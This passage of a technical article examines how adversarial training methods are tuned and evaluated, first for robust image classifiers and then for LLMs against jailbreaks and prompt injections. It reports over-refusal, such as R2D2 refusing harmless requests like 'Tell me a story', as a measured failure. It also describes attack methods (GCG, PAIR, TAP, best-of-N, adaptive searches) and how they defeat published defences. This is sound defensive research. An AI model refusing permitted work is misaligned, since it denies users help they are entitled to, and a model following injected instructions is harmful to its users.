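| C&W | 53.91 | 53.83 | −0.08 |
| AutoAttack | 52.55 | 52.69 | 0.14 |

SAAD leads IGDM by 0.14 points under AutoAttack, or 14 test images. If the two networks differ on 10% of the images, the standard error of the difference is 0.32 points. IGDM leads slightly under the other three attacks. The baseline figures are also identical to those in the 15-teacher table, which seem to come from single training runs. With other teachers, IGDM's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.5 points across seeds. So this comparison provides no evidence that either method is more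 robust. Lee and Chung say only that SAAD matches or slightly exceeds IGDM here, since they designed SAAD for teachers that transfer poorly.

The baseline may also have had an unsuitable weight. Lee and Chung set IGDM's $\alpha$ to 1 on CIFAR-10, which they describe as following the original design. The original paper's appendix gives 5 or 10 for this student and dataset when IGDM is added to AdaAD. Three teachers appear in both papers, so we can compare how much IGDM improved on AdaAD in each:

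| Teacher | Original paper: AdaAD (%) | Original paper: with IGDM (%) | Gain | SAAD paper: AdaAD (%) | SAAD paper: with IGDM (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, WRN-34-10 | 52.79 | 54.02 | 1.23 | 53.24 | 53.45 | 0.21 |
| Chen, WRN-34-20 | 52.47 | 53.45 | 0.98 | 52.43 | 52.55 | 0.12 |
| Cui, WRN-28-10 | 50.86 | 51.29 | 0.43 | 50.50 | 50.79 | 0.29 |

With Chen's WRN-34-20, the AdaAD results agree almost exactly, so the two setups seem comparable. Yet IGDM gained a full point in its own paper and hardly anything in the rerun. Its original score of 53.45% is higher than SAAD's 52.69%. Part of that score may come from selection bias, if Lee and colleagues chose $\alpha$ on the test set, and other details of the setups may differ. But the lower weight is a plausible reason for the smaller gains, and retuning it could easily reverse the 0.14-point lead.

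Huang and colleagues also reported that AdaIAD, a second version of their method that combines AdaAD with IAD, beat AdaAD by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100. When Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same teachers and student, AdaIAD was 0.2 points behind on CIFAR-10 and level on CIFAR-100. The rerun used the same CIFAR-10 teacher and number of epochs (200) as the example command in Huang and colleagues' public code.

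### Auditing a lead of 5.4 points

With Bartoldson's teacher, SAAD had 50.34% accuracy under AutoAttack and IGDM had 44.94%. Both figures are averages of three seeds, with standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.16 points. A difference of 5.4 points between equally good methods is too large to come from luck with 10,000 test images or from a search over any reasonable number of settings.

The attack gap doesn't explain it either, since SAAD's lead is 5.8 points under PGD-20 and shrinks by only 0.4 points under the stronger attack. Lee and Chung also tested students of Gowal's WRN-28-10 against three attacks that don't use the network's gradients. SAAD led IGDM by about six points under each, and all three left accuracy higher than PGD did, as expected without gradient masking.

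However, the two training procedures differ in more than the loss. SAAD uses stochastic weight averaging, which means that the final network's weights are an average over the later epochs, here from about epoch 95 on. The baselines in the main table don't use it. Lee and Chung added weight averaging to all the baselines in an appendix, though only for Gowal's teacher. Their results allow three comparisons:

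| Comparison | IGDM: clean (%) | IGDM: AutoAttack (%) | SAAD: clean (%) | SAAD: AutoAttack (%) | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main table | 85.67 | 44.76 | 83.69 | 50.35 | 5.6 |
| Weight averaging for both | 86.09 | 48.18 | 83.69 | 50.35 | 2.2 |
| Same, with SAAD-C | 86.09 | 48.18 | 86.39 | 49.72 | 1.5 |

About 60% of the lead disappears when both methods use weight averaging. Lee and Chung rightly conclude that the gains are not merely due to averaging, but averaging accounts for more of the lead over IGDM than the new loss does. The last row is the fairest comparison because the two networks have almost the same clean accuracy. A lead of 1.5 points is probably still real, but it is less certain than the original one because the appendix gives no spread between seeds for the averaged baselines and IGDM still has its low weight of 1.

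Checkpoint choice may explain much of the same difference. Lee and Chung don't state which checkpoint they report in the main tables, but the baselines appear to be last checkpoints. Their student trained with plain PGD has 40.9% accuracy under AutoAttack. Zi and colleagues trained a similar network for 300 epochs and measured 44.7% at the best checkpoint and 41.0% at the last.

This matters because the methods lose different amounts by the end of training. With Bartoldson's teacher, RSLAD's accuracy under PGD-20 fell by 5.4 points from its peak, while SAAD's fell by 0.9. If the main table does report last checkpoints, adding these drops back gives a rough estimate of the best ones:

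| Method | Last checkpoint, PGD-20 (%) | Drop from peak (points) | Estimated best checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSLAD | 47.2 | 5.4 | 52.6 |
| SAAD | 53.4 | 0.9 | 54.3 |

SAAD's lead over RSLAD would then fall from 6.2 points to 1.7. Lee and Chung don't report such a drop for IGDM with this teacher, but in their 2026 study IGDM lost 5.1 points with another confident teacher. A similar loss here would put IGDM's best checkpoint near 52.6% also, leaving SAAD less than two points ahead.

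Weight averaging and early stopping both reduce the harm from robust overfitting, so we should not subtract both effects from SAAD's lead. Subtracting either one alone seems to leave SAAD about two points ahead. A direct test would use weight averaging for both methods and choose every checkpoint on validation images.

Two of Lee and Chung's other experiments suggest that the entropy weights help. In the first, adding the weights to ARD, RSLAD and AdaAD gave accuracies of 50.4%, 50.5% and 52.0% under the C&W attack, compared with about 48% for each method with weight averaging alone. In the second, they weighted each image by the teacher's entropy on the clean image instead of the attacked one. With Gowal's teacher, this gave an AutoAttack accuracy of 47.9%, no better than IGDM with weight averaging.

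The overall scale of the loss is another possible confound. A confident teacher has low entropy on most images, so SAAD's weights can shrink the whole loss as well as change how much each image counts relative to the others. Multiplying the loss by a constant $c$ has the same effect on gradient descent as multiplying the learning rate by $c$ and dividing the weight decay by $c$. Pang and colleagues found that changing the weight decay alone could change robust accuracy by several points. A baseline that gives every image the same weight, equal to SAAD's average, would show how much of the gain comes from weighting some images more than others.

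A developer who is free to change the teacher may not need SAAD at all. In the 15-teacher table, plain RSLAD with Chen's WRN-34-10 as the teacher reaches 52.2% accuracy, higher than SAAD reaches with either Bartoldson's or Gowal's teacher. Chen's network produced the best student under all six methods, so its advantage is not luck. Lee and Chung argue that the teacher is often fixed in practice, and that developers rarely know beforehand whether it will be a good one. SAAD is most useful in that situation, because it did well with every teacher they tried.

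### Tuning the weights for a new teacher

The teacher affects the result more than the loss does, so the search should include it. Lee and Chung's 2026 study gives a way to screen teachers without training any students. The developer trains one ordinary network against PGD, takes the training images it misclassifies at its most robust epoch, and attacks each candidate teacher on those images. In the study, a teacher's average entropy on these attacked images correlated strongly with the robustness of its students. The developer should use this measure only to compare teachers with good robust accuracy, because a network that guesses at random has the highest entropy.

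Public teachers have normally trained on all of CIFAR-10's training images, including any that the developer holds back for validation. Validating on those images could slightly favour weights that make the student rely more on the teacher, which is a reason to rank the candidates on CIFAR-10.2 instead.

The grid for IGDM's $\alpha$ should be spaced multiplicatively, for example 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100, since the published values differ by a factor of a thousand. A finer grid is of little use on a plateau where the accuracies at neighbouring values differ by a few test images. For a weight like $\beta$, where accuracy drops suddenly, it is safer to choose a value some distance from the drop. In Lee and Chung's sweep, $\beta = 0.1$ keeps about two thirds of the gain in clean accuracy from $\beta = 0.2$ and is much further from the drop.

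Computation is a large part of why people reuse loss weights from earlier work. On one graphics card, Lee and Chung measured 10.9 epochs per hour for RSLAD, 4.8 for SAAD and 1.2 for AdaAD with IGDM. A run of 200 epochs therefore takes 18, 41 and 171 hours, and trying five values of $\alpha$ for IGDM would take more than a month. With equal computing time, SAAD would get about four runs for every one with IGDM.

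Lee and colleagues tested a faster version of IGDM that may help with the search. It runs the training attack on the student alone, which cut the time per epoch from 11.2 to 3.4 minutes in their setup but lowered AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 30.3% to 29.3%. A developer could use this version to compare values of $\alpha$, then train the best two or three with the full method. They have not tested whether the same weights work best in both versions, so it would be wise to include a lower-ranked value in the full runs.

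## Tuning language models against sets of harmful prompts

Developers also use adversarial training on chatbots to make them refuse harmful requests even when the user disguises them or adds text meant to get past the refusal (a jailbreak). As with image classifiers, they train several versions and keep the one that does best under attack. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a fixed set that the attacker gets the model to fulfil. There can be thousands of answers, so a second model, the judge, normally decides which are harmful.

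Write $f(x_i)$ for the model's answer to the attacked prompt $x_i$, and let the judge $c$ return 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. With $N$ prompts,

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i)\big).$$

A lower score is better here. Luck and the attack gap can distort the choice as before, and a model can also be chosen because it gives harmful answers that the judge misses.

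### The settings and the missing boundary

CAT, a method from Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, has most of the settings that developers tune. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a list of numbers, its embedding. CAT attacks the embeddings with gradient steps, much as PGD attacks pixels, and then minimises

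$$-\alpha_t \log f(y \mid x+\delta) \;+\; \alpha_a \log f(\hat y \mid x+\delta) \;-\; \alpha_u \log f(y' \mid x').$$

The first term makes a refusal $y$ more likely, the second makes the harmful answer $\hat y$ less likely, and the third keeps the model answering ordinary requests $x'$. In preliminary experiments, the second term tended to dominate and models stopped answering harmless requests, so Xhonneux and colleagues limited it.

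CAT also limits how far the attack can move each embedding. This limit is another setting to tune, since a real attacker on a chatbot types words and can ignore it, whereas for an image classifier a limit such as 8/255 is part of the robustness claim. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, dropped the embedding limit and restricted the attack only by its number of steps. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, perturb values deeper inside the network. They tried different sets of layers, settled on four evenly spaced ones, and searched for a perturbation size in every experiment.

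There is no agreed limit on what the attacker may do. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024), a benchmark for jailbreaks and defences, allows any possible input. Probably no useful model can withstand every possible prompt, so the true worst case is little help in choosing between candidates. An attack success rate is informative only together with the attacker's limits, such as the number of queries and whether the attacker can see the weights.

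### Attacking a candidate can take longer than training it

GCG, one of the strongest automated attacks, uses gradients to search for a string of tokens to add to a prompt. Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on one graphics card to attack a single prompt on a model with 7 billion parameters, or 33 hours for 100 prompts. According to Xhonneux and colleagues' figures, training a model of that size with CAT takes about 42 minutes on the same kind of card. Scoring a candidate on 100 prompts would take almost 50 times as long as training it. For the image networks in the earlier example, running AutoAttack on the final networks took only a third of the training computation. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), creating jailbreaks used far more computation than training, at about 80% of the project's 5,200 GPU hours compared with 6%.

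This gives developers a strong reason to use few prompts or a faster substitute for the attack. Xhonneux and colleagues suggest the embedding attack as a substitute, since its loss had a correlation of 0.99 with the loss under GCG. But judging by the p-value they report, 0.0075, they computed this correlation from only four models. Those models were also all trained with the same method under different settings, so the correlation might not hold between methods.

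### Why HarmBench has two sets of behaviours and two judges

HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours in categories such as cybercrime and misinformation. Mazeika and colleagues set aside 100 for validation and 410 for testing, and they forbid tuning an attack or a defence on the test behaviours or on others with the same meaning. They also supply one judge for development and another for the final score.

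Their reason is that people on both sides try hard to improve the score, so any weakness in how it is computed will eventually affect the results. Several earlier attacks had used the same judge to find successful prompts and to report the success rate. A further reason applies to attack methods, since a researcher who adjusts an attack by hand for each known behaviour no longer has an automated attack, and only new behaviours would reveal this.

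The two judges tend to make the same mistakes. On about 600 answers that people had also labelled, the test judge made 41 errors and the validation judge 51, with 26 in common. If their errors were unrelated, they would share only three or four. Mazeika and colleagues still consider the judges distinct enough. (They also report that the validation judge agreed with people 88.6% of the time, which would mean about 68 errors, not 51.) The validation judge was trained on half of the test judge's training data, which may explain some of the overlap. So a model that exploits the validation judge's mistakes could often fool the test judge too.

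### R2D2 against familiar and unfamiliar attacks

Mazeika and colleagues also proposed R2D2, an adversarial training method that defends against GCG. To save time, it keeps a pool of 180 attacked prompts and improves a few of them at each training step, instead of starting every attack from scratch. The table compares the resulting model with Zephyr, a similar model without adversarial training, and with Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta trained against attacks written by people.

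| Attack | Zephyr: success (%) | R2D2: success (%) | Llama 2: success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (used to train R2D2) | 69.5 | 5.5 | 32.5 |
| AutoDAN | 75.0 | 17.0 | 0.5 |
| PAIR | 58.8 | 48.0 | 9.3 |
| TAP | 66.5 | 60.8 | 9.3 |

AutoDAN evolves new jailbreaks from hand-written ones. In PAIR and TAP, another language model repeatedly rewrites the request based on the target's answers. R2D2, which is trained against GCG, reduces GCG's success by 64 points but TAP's by only 6. A developer who compared R2D2 and Llama 2 only on GCG would pick R2D2, which leads by 27 points, even though PAIR succeeds against R2D2 five times as often as against Llama 2. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that training may need to include several different kinds of attack.

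### How later methods chose their settings

Xhonneux and colleagues trained CAT on HarmBench's training prompts and tested it on the first 40 test behaviours, using GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. Training used none of these attacks, so the test is a fair check on whether robustness to changed embeddings carries over to changed text. The team chose some settings in preliminary experiments and wrote that better settings alone should give considerably better results. A later method that beats the published CAT scores may therefore do so only because it was tuned more.

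To guard against this, Hu and colleagues took the unusual step of tuning all the settings on CAT and reusing them for their own method, DAT, which applies CAT to a wider range of prompts. Any advantage from tuning therefore went to CAT. They also gave both methods the same number of weight updates. For each harmful behaviour, DAT uses a language model that can infer a prompt from its answer to generate 1,000 prompts, and trains on the 16 most effective.

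DAT's final test used 100 behaviours from a different benchmark, JailbreakBench, but the judge that picked the 16 prompts also scored the final answers. One of the test attacks also generates prompts by the same method as the training data, so the results under GCG and PAIR are better evidence than the result under that attack.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* used a training method that produces one checkpoint per round, and chose among the checkpoints by measuring attack success on 50 prompts that did not appear in the main evaluation. Keeping the selection and evaluation prompts separate is right, though 50 prompts are very few.

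A newer method, from *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026), resembles the distillation losses in the previous section, except that the teacher and student start as the same model. The student answers the attacked prompt, while the teacher sees the original request, which it normally refuses. At each token of the student's answer, training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. This also teaches the student to stop after it has begun to comply, which training on a fixed refusal does not necessarily do. On two models, the method had lower attack success than DAT when measured by the best attack, but it still refused too many harmless requests.

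### Small sets of prompts

When attacks succeed on 5% of prompts, the standard error of the measured success rate is 1.3 percentage points with 300 prompts, 2.2 with 100 and 3.4 with 40. Suppose attacks succeed on 3% of prompts against one model and 5% against another, and the outcomes differ on 6% of prompts. By the earlier rule for validation sets, telling the two models apart would take about 600 prompts, which is more than HarmBench has.

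Scores of zero need care because the usual formula then gives a standard error of zero. One of Xhonneux and colleagues' models withstood all three main attacks on all 40 prompts. A model that an attack breaks 7% of the time would also score zero on 40 prompts about once in 18 tries. Selection makes such a score more likely. If a developer compares 25 checkpoints on 50 prompts, each with a true attack success rate of 5%, and the results are independent, there is an 86% chance that at least one checkpoint scores zero. Checkpoints from one run tend to fail on the same prompts, so the real chance would be lower.

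Applying several jailbreaks to the same request provides less information than using the same number of independent prompts. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) tested on 3,108 prompts, made by adding jailbreaks to two sets of requests. Suppose a developer combines 200 requests with six jailbreaks each, and results for the same request have a correlation of 0.5. The 1,200 prompts then provide only about as much information as 340 independent ones. The paper's test also mixes jailbreaks from training with new ones. For selection, it is better to report these two groups separately, since a model could improve only on the jailbreaks from training.

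### Different judges, different winners

Sheshadri and colleagues scored their experiments with two judges. For the original Llama 3 8B attacked with PAIR, the StrongREJECT judge gave a success rate of 8.9% and HarmBench's judge gave 54.0%. Even the lower figure may be too high, because a manual check suggested that in some cases most of the successes StrongREJECT reported were false positives.

The choice of judge can also affect whether one method seems better than another. On Llama 2, PAIR's attack success rate, as measured by StrongREJECT, was 6.5% after R2D2 training and 3.0% after training against embedding attacks. With HarmBench's judge, the rates were 18.0% and 17.7%. A developer comparing only these two methods would see a twofold difference with StrongREJECT and almost none with HarmBench's judge, although Sheshadri and colleagues found that the overall pattern of results was similar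 with both.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared judges with human labels on 596 answers. HarmBench's judge found 97.4% of the harmful answers, but 16.5% of the answers it flagged were harmless. Three general chat models flagged fewer harmless answers in most cases, but they found only 6% to 65% of the harmful ones. On these answers, using HarmBench's judge would give about 17% more successful jailbreaks than using the human labels, while the worst chat model would give less than a tenth as many as the human labels.

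Gao recommends correcting the success rate for the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. Precision has to be measured on similar models, because it falls as harmful answers become rarer. If half of all answers are harmful, a judge that finds 97% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones has a precision of 95%, and the measured success rate is 51%. If only 2% are harmful, the same judge's precision is 28%, and the measured rate is 6.8%. So a developer should have people label answers from the leading candidates, including some that the judge did not flag.

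Such errors also accumulate when an attacker makes many attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a human audit in which judges did no better than chance, on average, on answers from adversarial tests. It attributes some of the reported success of best-of-N, an attack that tries many random variations of a prompt, to judge errors. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers at random, at least one of 100 attempts on a perfectly safe model will seem to succeed 63% of the time. The attacker keeps the best of many noisy scores, so here selection bias makes the model look worse than it is. The paper warns that judges may be even less reliable on adversarially trained models, which the audit did not cover.

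Some methods also use a judge during training. In Akhondzadeh and colleagues' method, an answer to an attacked prompt counts towards the loss only if the judge gives it a harmfulness score above 0.5. Training therefore does not directly discourage harmful answers that the judge misses, and the same judge would miss them again when scoring the finished model.

### Refusing too much

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so developers also need to measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the style of HarmBench's behaviours and tried them on several models. MMLU, in the last column, is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

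| Model | GCG success (%) | PAIR success (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 75 | 87.5 | 100 | 60.3 |
| Zephyr with R2D2 | 0 | 60 | 42.5 | 61.7 |
| Zephyr with their method | 5 | 10 | 99 | 56.7 |

(The 99 cannot be exact, since each request counts for 2.5 points, and the paper's text gives 40% for R2D2 under PAIR instead of 60%.)

R2D2 refuses more than half of the harmless requests, including "Tell me a story", but a developer who looked only at GCG success and MMLU would choose it because it has the lowest GCG success and the highest MMLU score. The MMLU score doesn't reflect these refusals because evaluators usually run MMLU without the formatting that marks a message as coming from a user. With that formatting, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions. It also tended to answer both harmless and harmful requests when they began with "Could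 you please". The harmful training prompts are mostly commands, so the model seems to have learned, in part, to refuse commands. The harmless prompts in an over-refusal test should therefore have the same grammatical form as the harmful ones.

One way to include over-refusal in the selection is to set a limit on it, like the earlier budget for lost clean accuracy. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) applies a similar rule to a defence that checks answers as the model writes them. The researchers looked for the setting that caught the most harmful answers on validation data, but gave priority to keeping over-refusal low. The best setting was 0.4 for one family of models and 0.7 for two others, so copying it from one model to another would be risky.

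It makes sense to set the limit relative to the original model. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* found that even before any training, Llama 2 7B's compliance rate on harmless requests in XSTest was 22 to 28 percentage points lower than the other models' rates. These requests look harmful, so a developer should test everyday requests too.

Over-refusal scores are also noisy. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* used 86 prompts from XSTest and 105 from another set. With 86 prompts, a refusal rate of 10% has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. When many candidates are close to the over-refusal limit, some will pass only because they were lucky with the harmless prompts. The final test of the selected candidate therefore needs new harmless prompts as well as new harmful ones.

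### Twelve defences retested

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Some defences are meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injections, in which the model wrongly follows instructions in text from an outside source, such as an email.

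Three of the 12 defences rely on training against attacks. A benchmark's fixed attacks reportedly succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, and an adaptive search raised this to 96%. Adaptive attacks succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers on HarmBench and in every case tried against StruQ. Nasr and colleagues attribute these failures to training on fixed or weak attacks, and think optimising the attacks during training is more promising. The study did not include R2D2, CAT or DAT, which all do this to some extent.

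For defences against prompt injection, the study gives results under both a fixed attack and an adaptive one. These are for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Defence | Fixed attack: success (%) | Adaptive search: success (%) | User tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 75 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 73 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 39 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 39 |
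| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 72 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 59 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 58 |

The fixed attack greatly understates the danger but ranks the eight systems fairly well, with a rank correlation of about 0.83. A fixed attack can therefore be useful for discarding poor candidates, but not once scores reach zero. With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded against the eight systems, so a developer using it to tune a defence for that model would have had no basis for choosing among them. The adaptive search succeeded against the same systems between 47% and 81% of the time.

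PIGuard resisted the search best, but Gemini completed only about half as many user tasks with it as without a defence. This is the same problem as over-refusal, and a developer who ranked defences by attack success alone would miss it.

MetaSecAlign's training made its base model, Llama 3.3 70B, somewhat harder to attack. The search needed a median of 14 queries to find its first success before the training and 37 after it. That may matter against an attacker limited to 20 attempts. Against an attacker with no such limit, the training lowered the success rate only from 100% to 96%.

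Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the same systems. Of the 29 comparable scenarios, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. Together, the competitors had many more chances than the search, but the best of those who tried all 29 still succeeded in 75%.

They warn developers not to treat their automated attacks as a target. After a developer has ranked candidates with the adaptive search, a good final test would be to have human attackers who know how the defence works try requests that the developer has kept out of both training and tuning.
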